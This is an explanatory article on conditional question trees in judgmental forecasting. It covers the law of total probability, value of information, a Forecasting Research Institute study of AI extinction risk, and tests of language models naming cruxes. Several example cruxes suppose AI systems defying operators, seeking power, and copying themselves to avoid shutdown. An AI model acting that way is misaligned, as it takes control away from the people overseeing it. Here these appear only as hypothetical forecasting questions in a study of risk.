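# Building and filling conditional question trees with language models

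## What a conditional question tree is and why models are used to build one

A conditional question tree is a diagram that connects a yes/no question about the distant future to several questions about nearer events, with a probability on every branch. It is used in judgmental forecasting, in which people make numerical forecasts by weighing evidence and arguments, usually without a statistical model. Most research in that field has tried to identify accurate forecasters and improve their forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) instead addresses the choice of questions, and proposes the tree as a way to find good ones.

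The distant question at the end of the tree is called the ultimate question, or U. Policymakers often have one in mind without having written it down, such as what climate change will do over the next century. McCaslin and colleagues give a more precise example, whether more than 2 billion people will die or be displaced because of climate change by 2100. Policymakers can't wait that long for the answer, but the average global temperature in 2040 will be known sixty years sooner, and knowing it would shift most people's estimates somewhat.

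A crux is a yes/no question that resolves sooner than U and whose answer would change the probability of U. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) compares three possible cruxes for a U about whether the United States will have a recession in the next two years. A good one is whether investment in AI data centers will plateau or contract in the next six months, because it is concrete and bears directly on the economy. Whether the Democratic Party will win the House in the fall may also be informative, but only through the effect of a change in political control on the economy. The least useful is whether the economy will "show signs of weakness". It sounds the most relevant, but two people could look at the same figures and disagree about the answer.

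Some work on language models uses "crux" in a narrower sense. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) defines a crux as a sub-question on which a model's rollouts disagree and whose answer may have altered the conclusion. A rollout is one complete run of a model on a question, including its reasoning and answer. Under this definition, a point on which every rollout agrees is not a crux, even if the conclusion depends on it. Conditional question trees normally use the broader sense. In either sense, as Reber and colleagues note, naming cruxes in advance shows people what to find out before they decide.

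Every question in the tree, including U, is a node. A finished node has a date and resolution criteria, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no. Experts rarely speak this precisely. They say things like "major progress in interpretability by 2030" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside an AI model), and someone then has to decide what counts as major. Forecasters call rewriting such a statement as a finished node "operationalization".

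### A tree with one crux

The smallest possible tree has one crux and one ultimate question. The following example is invented, numbers included.

U is "an AI system causes a disaster with over 1,000 deaths before 2040". The crux, c, is "by the end of 2028 a government orders a deployed AI system shut down after it acted against its operators' instructions". A forecaster supplies three probabilities:

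- P(c) = 0.30, the probability that a government issues such an order in time.
- P(U|c) = 0.25, the probability of the disaster on the supposition that the order comes.
- P(U|not-c) = 0.08, the probability of the disaster on the supposition that it does not.

The second and third are conditional probabilities, and the vertical bar reads as "given". A conditional probability doesn't measure how likely the condition itself is. Someone who thinks a shutdown order is very unlikely can still have a firm view about what one would mean.

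Those three numbers fix a fourth. Picture 1,000 possible futures. In 300 of them the order comes, and a quarter of those, 75, also contain the disaster. In the other 700 no order comes, and 8% of those, 56, contain the disaster. That makes 131 futures out of 1,000, or 13.1%. In symbols:

P(U) = P(c) × P(U|c) + P(not-c) × P(U|not-c) = 0.30 × 0.25 + 0.70 × 0.08 = 0.131

This is the law of total probability. It holds because c must come out one way or the other and cannot come out both ways, so the two branches cover every future once. The whole tree has four paths:

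| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Order and disaster | 0.30 × 0.25 | 0.075 |
| Order, no disaster | 0.30 × 0.75 | 0.225 |
| No order, disaster | 0.70 × 0.08 | 0.056 |
| No order, no disaster | 0.70 × 0.92 | 0.644 |

P(U) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between them, closer to the one on the more likely branch. A forecaster who gave the three numbers above and also put P(U) at 5% would contradict herself, because the first path alone contributes 7.5%.

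People find that the tree gives a different figure from their first guess. *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization* (Molly, 2025) describes an imaginary expert who starts at about 10% for some U without having thought hard about it. The expert then considers a related event, estimates how likely it is and what each outcome would imply for U, does the algebra and arrives at 13%. Building the tree made the expert use knowledge that the first guess had left out, but it added no new facts about the world.

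Conditional forecasts also show how much a forecaster's estimate of U would change on learning whether c happened, which separate forecasts of c and U do not show. Suppose a second forecaster agrees that P(c) is 0.30 and P(U) is 0.131, but thinks a shutdown order has no bearing on the disaster. Her two conditional probabilities are both 0.131. The two forecasters would look identical on a platform that asked each question separately, but they would react quite differently to news of an order. Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* gives this as a reason for asking such questions in linked form. On Metaculus, a forecasting platform, the crux is the "parent" question and the question that depends on it is the "child". Users forecast the child twice, once for each answer to the parent.

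### Trees with more cruxes

A larger tree is read from the top down. The first node shows today's date and the current estimate of P(U). The earliest crux comes next, with a branch for yes and a branch for no. If a second crux follows, its probability appears once under each branch, because the answer to the first may make the second more or less likely. Each path ends with a revised probability of U, given the answers along that path.

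Adding cruxes doesn't change the arithmetic, but each new yes/no crux doubles the number of paths to add up. One crux requires three probabilities, as above, two require seven, and four require 31. Ten would require 2,047, which is more than any expert will supply.

Bayesian networks address this problem. A Bayesian network is a diagram in which arrows run between uncertain events, never in a loop, and each event has a table of probabilities that depends only on the events with arrows leading directly into it. Nobody has to estimate a direct connection between two events that no arrow joins. For example, exposure to a virus affects a test result only through infection. Once a doctor knows whether the patient is infected, knowing about the exposure doesn't help predict the result, so the table for the test can leave it out. McCaslin and colleagues define a conditional tree as a simplified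 Bayesian network. The simplified version is easier to teach to experts who have never worked with the full one.

### Evidence and cause

The gap between P(U|c) = 0.25 and P(U|not-c) = 0.08 doesn't necessarily mean that ordering an AI system to be shut down makes a disaster more likely. A shutdown order would be evidence that deployed systems disobey their operators, and such systems make the world more dangerous whether or not anyone issues an order. The order itself might well make the world safer, so a minister would be wrong to conclude from these two numbers alone that one should never be issued.

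One event can be evidence for another without causing it. In the textbook example, wet grass in the morning is a good reason to think it rained overnight, but watering the lawn does not bring rain. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, an essay on markets where people bet on conditional questions, makes the same distinction between observing an event and causing it. A 90% chance of A given B applies to someone who sees B happen, but does not carry over to someone who makes B happen. In *Prediction market does not imply causation*, the blogger dynomight gives the joking example that bettors would rate the blog's readers as more charming than other people, even though reading it makes nobody charming.

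McCaslin and colleagues allowed both kinds of link in their trees and did not ask experts which kind they had in mind. That is sensible for a tool meant to find warning signs, since an event can be a useful warning sign without causing the outcome. But it means the numbers can be interpreted in more than one way. When the Forecasting Research Institute, the group behind the study, summarized it online, a commenter, Will Aldred, asked about "warning shots", incidents that reveal a danger before it causes the most harm. Such an incident suggests that AI is more dangerous than people thought, but it might also frighten governments and companies into acting, and Aldred did not think it obvious which effect would be larger. He added that the most dangerous systems would probably be good at giving no warning, which makes the evidence even harder to interpret. The institute replied that experts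 might expect some kinds of incident to provoke no useful reaction, or to be hard to recover from.

The 0.25 in the running example is the forecaster's estimate for a world in which the order has come, so it has to reflect both what the order reveals and how people then respond.

### Which cruxes are worth asking

A tree can have more cruxes than anyone has time to follow, so its builders need a way to measure which ones matter most. They usually use value of information (VOI), which is how much learning the answer to a crux would reduce uncertainty about U, averaged over the possible answers and weighted by their probability. A crux has high VOI if its answer is uncertain and would substantially change the forecast. An event that would transform the forecast but will almost certainly never happen has low VOI, as does an uncertain event unrelated to U.

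The averaging in VOI matters because one outcome alone can leave the forecaster less certain than before. In the running example, a shutdown order would raise the forecast from 13.1% to 25%, which is closer to even odds and so leaves her less certain. If no order came, the forecast would fall to 8% and she would be more certain. Averaged over both outcomes, her uncertainty falls.

The average movement of the forecast, however, is always zero. A 30% chance of rising by 11.9 points balances a 70% chance of falling by 5.1. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. VOI therefore reflects how far apart the two possible revised forecasts are and how likely each one is, not which way the answer is likely to move her forecast.

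Plain VOI is hard to compare between forecasters who start from different probabilities. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of Adeeb, who puts U at one in a million. By the law of total probability, he can expect at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever learning something that raises his estimate to 0.1%. He has so little uncertainty to lose that even the best imaginable crux gets a tiny VOI from him. Percent of maximum VOI corrects for this by measuring the uncertainty a crux is expected to remove as a share of the total, which is what learning the answer to U itself would remove. Adeeb and a forecaster who starts at 13.1% can then compare their rankings.

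### Why people want trees, and why they use models

The main attraction of a conditional question tree is that it includes questions that can be answered early. Nobody can check a forecast about 2040 until 2040 arrives or the disaster happens, and by then the forecast is of little use. The crux in the running example has an answer eleven years earlier. In the meantime, people can watch for that answer, and they have already stated how each possible answer should change their estimate of U.

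However, the crux does not make the distant forecast fully testable. If a government issues the order in 2028, that is some evidence on whether 0.30 was a reasonable estimate for P(c). It does not settle whether 0.25 was right, and no one will ever find out what would have happened without the order. Dai and colleagues likewise note that measuring VOI is difficult because we only ever observe one of the two revised forecasts.

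Trees are also better suited to subjects where experts disagree about what causes what. Molly pictures predictability as a ladder, with phenomena that people understand well enough to agree on how they work at the top. Elections and economic indicators are in the middle, where pooling many people's forecasts gives useful answers. New technologies and their effects on society are at the bottom, because experts disagree about the causal links as well as the probabilities. A bare number from such an expert is easy to collect but hard to interpret. A tree lets other people dispute parts of the forecast separately, for example by accepting the expert's P(c) and rejecting the link to U, or the reverse.

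Getting the tree from experts takes the most work. For the Forecasting Research Institute's AI-risk study, McCaslin and colleagues conducted more than 20 expert interviews and drafted 75 questions, and they suggested handing some of the work to large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Someone must also find out later how each question came out. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) describe producing and resolving forecasting questions in large numbers as laborious, and built a system of models with web access to do both.

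Models have a second advantage besides cost. An interviewer cannot put the same question to the same expert thirty times and get thirty fresh answers, because the expert remembers the first. A model can start from nothing each time, and the spread among its rollouts shows where its reasoning is unsettled. Whether the questions and numbers that come out are any good is a separate matter, and several of the steps in building a tree exist to find out. In order, they are:

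1. Propose. A model or a person lists events that might change the probability of U. A first attempt at the running example's crux might be "an AI gets out of control and the authorities step in".
2. Operationalize. Someone turns the idea into a dated question with criteria. "The authorities" becomes a government and "step in" becomes a shutdown order, with a deadline at the end of 2028. The aim is a question that a resolver, the person or model who later decides how it came out and when, can settle without guesswork.
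3. Estimate. Forecasters or models arrange the nodes and supply the probabilities, here 0.30, 0.25 and 0.08.
4. Check. The builders look for incoherence, meaning sets of probabilities that break the laws of probability, such as a P(U) of 5% alongside those three numbers.
5. Repair. Where the estimates conflict, the builders change them as little as possible until they fit together. The technical name is coherentization.
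6. Rank. They calculate the VOI of each crux and decide which ones deserve attention.
7. Test. They find out whether the cruxes do what a crux should, which is to move forecasts when the answers arrive and to make those forecasts better. For a question about 2040 this cannot be done directly, so researchers practice on ultimate questions that resolve within weeks or months.

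## How experts and forecasters build a tree by hand

The most detailed account of building a tree without language models is the AI-risk study by McCaslin and colleagues, who worked on it from May 2022 to October 2023. Their ultimate question was whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They counted this as happening if the world population fell below 5,000 before 2100, with AI as a proximate cause. They interviewed 21 experts and 3 superforecasters (generalists with a strong record of accuracy on short-range questions).

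The experts were unusually worried about extinction. The researchers found them through their funder and their own contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the risk above 10%, while only one put it below 1%. In an earlier tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran on existential risks, the median expert's estimate was 3%. The researchers added the three superforecasters, who were all below 10%, to include less worried people. McCaslin and colleagues argue that a trial of a method doesn't need a representative sample. That is reasonable, but without such a sample, their list of cruxes can't be taken as the view of AI experts in general.

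### The one-hour interview

Each interviewee spent about an hour with one interviewer, who explained conditional trees in ten minutes or less and then asked for P(U). In their published guide, the researchers advise interviewers to press for a single number and to reject conditional answers, such as the chance of disaster if nobody does anything to prevent it.

The interviewer and interviewee spent most of the hour finding nodes, one for each of three future dates. For the first date, the interviewer asked for events that would raise P(U) a lot and that the interviewee considered at least 10% likely. After five or ten minutes of brainstorming, the interviewer read the list back and asked for the best one. The interviewee could combine several ideas with "and" or "or", as long as the result was still a yes/no question. They then added details and examples, and estimated P(U) given that the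 event happened. The interviewer added the node to a diagram on a shared screen and moved on to the next date, looking for an even stronger sign of danger.

The interviewers first used the dates 2030, 2050 and 2070. These didn't suit people who expected AI to advance quickly, so the interviewers began letting people choose their own. If someone's P(U) was already very high, the interviewer asked for events that would lower it instead.

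The 10% floor kept out events too unlikely to have much value of information. The shutdown order in the running example, at 30%, would have been well above it. But beyond setting this floor, the interviewers did not ask how likely each event was, which the researchers later regretted. An interview about the running example would have recorded the 13.1% and the 25% but not the 30%, which is needed to calculate the crux's value of information.

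### Writing 75 questions and discarding most of them

A team of eight writers wrote the finished questions from the interview notes. McCaslin and colleagues did not ask the experts to do this because they thought that drafting resolution criteria would waste interview time and that experts had no special talent for it. One writer drafted several versions of each question, the others criticized them, and whoever had conducted the interview made the final decision. The team looked for ways a question could resolve yes even though the event the expert had in mind had not happened, or no even though it had. They also moved thresholds and removed conditions when a question seemed almost certain to resolve one way.

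One expert, for example, had imagined AI denying large numbers of people control over their own lives in some administrative domain, followed by a feeble response. The finished question resolves yes if any of five things happens in a country by 2030, such as AI systems preventing at least 5% of voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or restricting the movement of more than 3% of residents for three months. For comparison, the writers noted that about 2.5% of voting-age Americans cannot vote because of a felony conviction. The final version omits the feeble response, so it also covers cases that provoke a strong one.

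The team ended up with 75 questions. A careful forecast took about 20 minutes, so rating them all would have taken each forecaster 25 hours. Eight superforecasters, all with a P(U) below 1%, therefore spent only about one minute per question estimating P(c) and P(U|c). The experts had less time, so five teammates or collaborators stood in for them. These proxies had spent a lot of time with worried experts and seemed likely to know what they would say. They ranked their ten favorite questions for each period and gave quick forecasts on only those.

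The main survey used thirteen questions. Eleven came from the interviews, and the other two were popular AI questions from Metaculus. Most of the eleven had scored well in the filter, but the researchers drew two at random from the bottom half to check whether the filter worked.

### Rating the cruxes and combining them

The same eight superforecasters spent about 20 minutes on each of the 13 questions. Eleven experts each answered three or six questions chosen at random, so each question had only four to six expert answers. On average, the superforecasters put P(U) at 0.25% and the experts put it at 16.8%.

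Respondents gave P(U), P(c) and P(U|c), and the survey software prompted them to revise answers that contradicted each other. They did not need to give P(U|not-c), because it follows from the other three. In the running example, the path through a shutdown order accounts for 0.075 of the total 0.131. The remaining 0.056 has to come from the 70% of futures with no order, so P(U|not-c) is 0.056 divided by 0.70, or 0.08.

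In a later survey, seven of the superforecasters rated eight more platform questions, plus two interview questions that had failed the filter.

Scores for individual cruxes are not enough to build a tree, because two cruxes may give much the same information. The researchers therefore took four high-scoring cruxes and asked the superforecasters about all 16 combinations of yes and no answers. For each combination, they asked how likely it was and what P(U) would be if it occurred. The 16 probabilities must add up to 100%, so 15 of them determine the last. Together with the 16 values of P(U), that makes the 31 numbers that any tree with four cruxes requires. Seven superforecasters filled in the spreadsheet, which also showed them the P(U) that their answers implied.

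The superforecasters' P(U) would rise to 10.7 times its current level if all four cruxes resolved yes, and fall to 0.3 times its current level if all four resolved no. The experts did not do this exercise, so their cruxes remain separate and do not form a complete tree.

The superforecasters' average P(U) in this survey was 0.94%, up from 0.25% in the main survey some months before. Two people accounted for the change, one going from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. McCaslin and colleagues could not tell whether events in the meantime or thinking through the scenarios had changed their minds.

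### How informative the cruxes were

The table gives the main results as a percentage of the maximum VOI, where 100% would be as good as learning the answer to U itself. "Alignment" here means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

| Crux | Date | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective | 2050 | 6.34% | not asked |
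| AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 2030 | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years | 2030 | 1.68% | 0.64% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power | 2050 | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible and affordable | 2030 | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 2070 | 0.54% | 10.19% |
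| No AI system is both highly capable and aligned | 2070 | 0.37% | 14.71% |
| Platform question: AI reaches parity with human intelligence | 2040 | 0.14% | 4.19% |

Among the superforecasters, 9 of the 13 interview questions scored higher than any of the 10 platform questions, whose top score was 0.28%. Interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as platform questions for the same period (p = .025). For questions resolving between 2050 and 2070, the ratio was eleven, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = .10).

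The comparison somewhat favors the interview questions. Most of them had already passed a filter for informativeness, and the same superforecasters ran the filter and rated the questions. The researchers chose the platform questions for popularity, and people who write questions for platforms are usually not trying to inform a forecast of extinction. As a check, the comparison included two interview questions from the bottom half of the filter. One scored 0.26%, just below the best platform questions, and the other scored 0.02%, below most of them. The interview questions' advantage may therefore come as much from having 75 questions to choose from as from the interviews themselves.

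The experts rated only two platform questions, and they ranked the one about parity with human intelligence third out of 13. The ninefold figure therefore applies only to superforecasters who think extinction is very unlikely.

The interviews turned up subjects that the platforms had neglected. One team member compared 31 of the experts' ideas about alignment with the platforms' existing questions and judged that 17 of the ideas were mostly or wholly missing.

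Both groups found questions about concrete harm from AI informative, but they differed sharply on alignment. The experts' top question was whether there would still be no AI system that is both capable and aligned by 2070. A yes would make the experts more worried but the average superforecaster slightly less worried. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the superforecasters took a yes to mean that nobody had built capable AI, which would make AI unlikely to kill everyone. As the question is worded, a yes could also mean that capable AI exists but is not aligned.

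The experts also expected to learn much more from the later questions, which averaged 5.9%, than from those resolving by 2030, which averaged 0.63%. This makes a tree less useful for early warning, since the cruxes that matter most to the worried experts resolve decades from now. The superforecasters saw little difference between the two periods.

### What went wrong

With so few people, one unusual answer could decide a ranking. The administrative crux scored 3.55% among the superforecasters largely because of one respondent, who got 25% of maximum VOI from it. This person gave the event only a 0.5% chance of happening but thought it would raise P(U) from 0.1% to 10%, which implies that half of their estimate of extinction risk came from this one unlikely event. The other seven averaged only about 0.5%, which would have put the question much lower in the ranking. McCaslin and colleagues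 kept the answer, arguing that an outlier among eight people may represent a real faction in a larger population. After correction for multiple comparisons, no two questions differed significantly in either group's ratings.

The interviews also had problems. People tended to propose dramatic, improbable events over more likely but duller ones, and the researchers suspect that their interviewing technique encouraged this. They also wonder whether the 10% floor was too low. Experts sometimes give higher probabilities to dangers in their field than superforecasters do, so an event that an expert puts just above the floor may look negligible to a superforecaster. Interviewers often ran out of time, and some interviewees, mostly older professors, would not keep to the format, which left notes that were hard or impossible to turn into questions.

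The proxies did badly at predicting what experts would find informative. For the 2030 questions, their ratings had a strong negative correlation with the experts' ratings. One of the two questions drawn from the bottom half, on AI systems buying goods and services autonomously, ranked second among the experts' 2030 questions. The proxies did moderately well on the later questions. Some of the mismatch may be noise, because each expert score is based on so few answers, but the proxies did poorly even though they knew these experts and their arguments well. Guessing which cruxes experts would value is the same task for a language model, except that the model doesn't know the experts personally.

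The superforecasters' snap judgments better predicted their own later ratings, but the filter still removed the million-deaths crux. That crux scored highest when the researchers restored it for the later survey.

This took a lot of work, and the experts were much less keen to rate questions than to suggest them. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shorter interviews in future, with only one or two questions written up from each. They thought language models could generate and filter questions, and help to interview people and combine what they say.

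### Why two camps still disagreed

The institute had already used cruxes to study a disagreement. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. *Risk Analysis* published a version in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, eleven skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were worried about AI. The median skeptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant 31. The ultimate question was whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

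The two groups had little effect on each other's estimates. The median skeptic went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median concerned participant from 25% to 20%. The skeptics had little to do with that drop. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three attributed the change to the attention AI risk had attracted since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023.

The researchers looked for cruxes that might bring the camps together by calculating each one's value of discrimination (VOD), which measures how much its answer is expected to shrink the disagreement between two forecasters. The best crux by this measure was whether METR, an organization that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The skeptics distrusted long theoretical arguments but would respond to a demonstration,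 while the concerned participants would be reassured if several more years of progress passed without one. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between the median pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

Individuals could still learn something from their cruxes, and at least half the people in each camp had one worth 5–10% of what they would gain from learning the answer to U itself. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate that size with a concerned participant who gives U a 25% chance and finds a crux with a one-in-five chance of resolving yes. A yes would lower the estimate to 6.2%, and a no would raise it to 29.7%. But the camps mostly had different cruxes. The concerned participants wanted to know about alignment research, while the skeptics wanted to know about lethal technologies and AI systems caught seeking power.

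The answer to one question can resolve a large disagreement. Suppose two forecasters both accept the running example's 25% and 8% but put the chance of a shutdown order at 90% and 5%. Their estimates of U are then 23.3% and 8.9%, yet they will agree completely once they know whether the order came. In its online summary, the Forecasting Research Institute argues that such a crux probably doesn't exist, since otherwise the two sides would already disagree less, but this example shows that the argument doesn't follow. Near-term answers do little, however, to settle a disagreement like the one between the skeptics and the concerned participants. In the earlier tournament, experts and superforecasters had often agreed about short-term AI developments and still disagreed about extinction.

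Their longer-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both camps thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median skeptic not until 2450. Over the next thousand years, they gave fairly similar odds of a severely bad outcome from AI, 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the skeptics. The skeptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones. Events before 2030 seem unlikely to settle this difference in starting assumptions.

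One highly informative crux for both camps was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people would see such a change as a sign of surprising new evidence. The question is awkward as a node because it doesn't specify what that evidence would be.

The two projects also gave opposite results on warning shots. In the tree study, the administrative crux nearly doubled the experts' P(U). In the adversarial collaboration, a series of escalating incidents that caused many deaths or great damage would have lowered the concerned camp's estimate, mostly because participants expected society to respond. The two groups of experts overlapped substantially. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the difference may come from the wording or from which few experts happened to be asked the administrative question.

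### Forecasts since the study

In August 2024 McCaslin and colleagues posted the ultimate question and four of the cruxes on Metaculus, along with conditional pairs linking them, and invited the public to forecast. None of the four had resolved as of the latest available forecasts, and the earliest deadline is 2030.

The new forecasts come from small groups and do not consistently favor either of the original camps. On Metaculus' *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, 16 forecasters gave a probability of 7.9% in January 2025, compared with 16% for the study's superforecasters and 37% for its experts. On Manifold's *Before 2030, will there be an AI-caused administrative disempowerment?*, a play-money market, a handful of traders put the same event at 34% in December 2025. Metaculus' *Between 2023 and 2030, will revenue from deep learning double every two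 years?* (2024) was at 40% in September 2025, above both camps. Metaculus' *Before 2050, will an AI system be shut down due to exhibiting power-seeking behavior?* was also above both camps, at 70% in October 2024.

For the million-deaths crux, the superforecasters had given 6% to the deaths and the failed response happening together. In Metaculus' version of the question (2024), forecasters assume the deaths have happened and judge only the response, so their 69% is not comparable with the superforecasters' 6%. On the ultimate question, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024), the forecast from 76 people was 2% in October 2025, between the two camps' estimates.

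Ranking the cruxes again would also require conditional forecasts. A thinly traded market on Manifold offers some, but in May 2026 its prices contradicted each other. P(U) was priced at 45% if developers shut down a power-seeking AI and 13% if they don't, so the overall P(U) must be at least 13%. It was also priced at 13% if deep learning revenue keeps doubling and 5% if it doesn't, so the overall P(U) can be at most 13%. Both can be true only if the revenue growth is certain and the shutdown impossible.

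McCaslin and colleagues propose returning to their original participants after the 2030 questions resolve to see whether they revise P(U) as much as they predicted.

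## Asking a model for candidate cruxes

Human interviewers had about an hour with each expert. A language model will answer the same request hundreds of times for a few dollars, so collecting candidate cruxes is easy, but finding the ones that matter is harder. Reber and colleagues compared three methods: asking the model in advance what the cruxes will be, taking them from the reasoning in one forecast, and collecting many forecasts to look for facts on which they contradict each other.

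### The three methods

Asking a model for cruxes in advance requires only a prompt, not a forecast. Reber and colleagues wrote eleven such prompts for Metaculus questions and sent each one five times. The simplest is a request for the key cruxes, each written as a neutral yes/no question with two opposing answers. The longest has the model imagine many independent copies of itself forecasting the question and predict where their reasoning will differ. Others have the model play a superforecaster advising a junior colleague, or argue for a high probability and then for a low one. In a "pre-mortem" prompt, the model assumes that the consensus forecast turned out badly wrong and works back to the fact that people missed.

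To take cruxes from a single rollout, the researchers gave the finished forecast to an extractor model. The model listed the forecast's factual claims, reasoning steps and unstated assumptions, then returned up to 30 premises whose reversal would change the forecast, starting with the most important. In the running example, a rollout might put the chance of a disaster at 20% based on the assumption that companies will let AI systems run power grids by 2032, so whether they will is a crux of that rollout.

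When there are many rollouts, the extractor reads two at a time and keeps only the facts on which they differ. For Metaculus questions, it first splits each forecast into numbered single-fact claims. It then marks which claims match, contradict each other, or appear in only one forecast, and turns each contradiction into a yes/no question. A crux must not restate the original question, and it must ask about the world rather than the forecast, which allows "Is inflation persistent?" but rules out "Does the forecast assume persistent inflation?"

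The extractor compares every pair, even when both forecasts give the same probability, because the reasoning behind them can be incompatible. Two rollouts could both put U at 13%, one because it predicts frequent AI accidents and effective government responses, the other because it predicts few accidents and no response.

Nine rollouts make 36 pairs and thirty make 435, but the same disagreements keep coming up. In forecasts of basketball games, the number of distinct cruxes rose from 4 with two rollouts to 28 with nine, and was still rising. Five of the nine rollouts found 61% of them. On Metaculus questions, the number leveled off at about five.

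These methods are inexpensive with small models. For one basketball game, asking in advance cost about 1.2 cents, reading a single rollout about a tenth of a cent, and comparing all 36 pairs an estimated 6 to 8 cents. Asking in advance cost more than reading one rollout because it took five calls, each of which included a stack of background reports. On Metaculus, with more rollouts and larger models, asking in advance cost about 78 cents per question and comparing pairs about $4. These figures leave out the cost of making the forecasts, which the researchers did not record.

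### Testing the methods against each other

Reber and colleagues tested whether the methods that use little compute find the same cruxes as the one that uses a lot. They ran about 30 rollouts for each of 15 Metaculus questions, on subjects such as elections, legislation and an airline's possible bankruptcy. Each rollout included its own web searches and combined three probability estimates.

They also used 59 games from March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. A model had already written three scouting reports on each team, one as a traditional analyst, one as a statistician and one as a matchup specialist. Each game had nine rollouts, one for each pairing of a report on one team with a report on the other. The rollouts read their two reports and did no searching of their own. All the forecasts, for both the games and the Metaculus questions, predate the outcomes.

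For each game or question, the researchers took up to 25 cruxes named in advance and up to 25 found by comparing many rollouts. They grouped paraphrases together, counting two cruxes as the same if settling one would necessarily settle the other. The overlap is the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists.

An ordinary language model would have needed about 13,000 judgments per game, and a million per Metaculus question, to compare every pair of rollout cruxes. The cap of 25 reduced the number of pairs, and a reranker, a model that scores how well two passages match without writing an answer, reduced the compute needed for each pair. The reranker did the matching for the main test in 6.4 hours of GPU time, an estimated 86 times less than an ordinary language model would have needed.

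The overlap is hard to interpret without a baseline. Many cruxes have no paraphrase in either list, so they form groups of one, which can't contain cruxes from both lists. To get a baseline, Reber and colleagues kept the groups fixed, shuffled the labels that mark which list each crux came from, and recalculated the overlap many times.

In a small invented example, a model names two cruxes in advance, both about governments shutting down AI systems. The rollouts also yield two, both about AI systems copying themselves onto outside computers. The matching puts the two shutdown cruxes in one group and the two copying cruxes in another. Neither group contains cruxes from both lists, so the overlap is 0%. The baseline is the average overlap when the labels are shuffled. There are six ways to choose which two of the four cruxes are labeled "named in advance". Two of them reproduce the division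 by subject and give an overlap of 0%. The other four put one crux with each label in each group and give 100%. The baseline is therefore 67%.

The baseline is thus the overlap to expect if both lists were random draws from the same source. A result below it means that the lists differ systematically. Reber and colleagues correctly describe the models as doing worse than a random shuffle, but this doesn't mean that they did worse than someone naming cruxes at random, whose questions would hardly match the rollouts' cruxes at all.

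| Cruxes compared with those from many rollouts | Basketball overlap | Basketball baseline | Metaculus overlap | Metaculus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named in advance | 13.4% | 39.2% | 39.9% | 70.9% |
| Named in advance, rescored for comparison with one rollout | 14.6% | 41.4% | 35.1% | 56.9% |
| Taken from one rollout | 18.8% | 25.1% | 48.5% | 44.0% |
| Taken from every rollout separately, then pooled | 28.2% | 30.8% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

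The cruxes named in advance fell well short of the baseline, in 55 of the 59 games and 13 of the 15 Metaculus questions. For the comparison with one rollout, the researchers removed the many-rollout cruxes that came from that rollout, so they rescored the advance cruxes on the reduced list.

One rollout did much better, but in basketball its cruxes still matched only 28.6% of those from many rollouts, compared with 37.8% for a random sample of the same size. On Metaculus, one rollout did about as well as a random sample, but this test was easier because the matching sorted each question's cruxes into only about five broad groups.

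The method in the last row reads each rollout separately and pools the results, rather than comparing pairs. It finds nearly the same cruxes with nine calls per game instead of 36, but the pooled list doesn't show which forecasts disagree with each other.

Several checks rule out simple explanations for the gap. Two random halves of the rollouts' cruxes overlapped with each other 3.4 times as much as they did with the advance cruxes, so the rollouts' cruxes were not too scattered for any list to match. The gap was about as large in the 29 games where the rollouts disagreed about the winner. It also appeared with three other model families (Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss), although its size varied.

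The vagueness of the advance cruxes explains little of the gap. In basketball, 91% of the rollouts' cruxes included a specific value, such as a team's turnover rate, while only 32% of the advance cruxes did. When the researchers asked for specific values, 97% of the advance cruxes had them. The gap then narrowed from 24.7 points to 16.4, but only because the baseline fell, while the overlap stayed at about 17%.

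Having a model predict its own forecasts also helped little. On average, a model anticipated its own cruxes only about one point better than it did another model's.

### Weaknesses of the test

On Metaculus, the model that named cruxes in advance had only the question text, not the rollouts' search results. When the question was whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, it named a sensible crux, whether the company had enough cash. The rollouts differed over details they had found online, such as the restructuring of Spirit Airlines, a rival, and a low score on a standard measure of bankruptcy risk. The model could hardly have predicted these disagreements without the search results.

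That objection doesn't apply to the basketball test, because there the model read all the scouting reports before naming its cruxes. But that model was gpt-5.4-nano, which is very small. On Metaculus, the larger gpt-5.4 named the cruxes without having the evidence. It costs about 40 times as much per token as the model that made the forecasts. Reber and colleagues did not test a strong model that had read the relevant news, which is what someone building a tree would naturally use.

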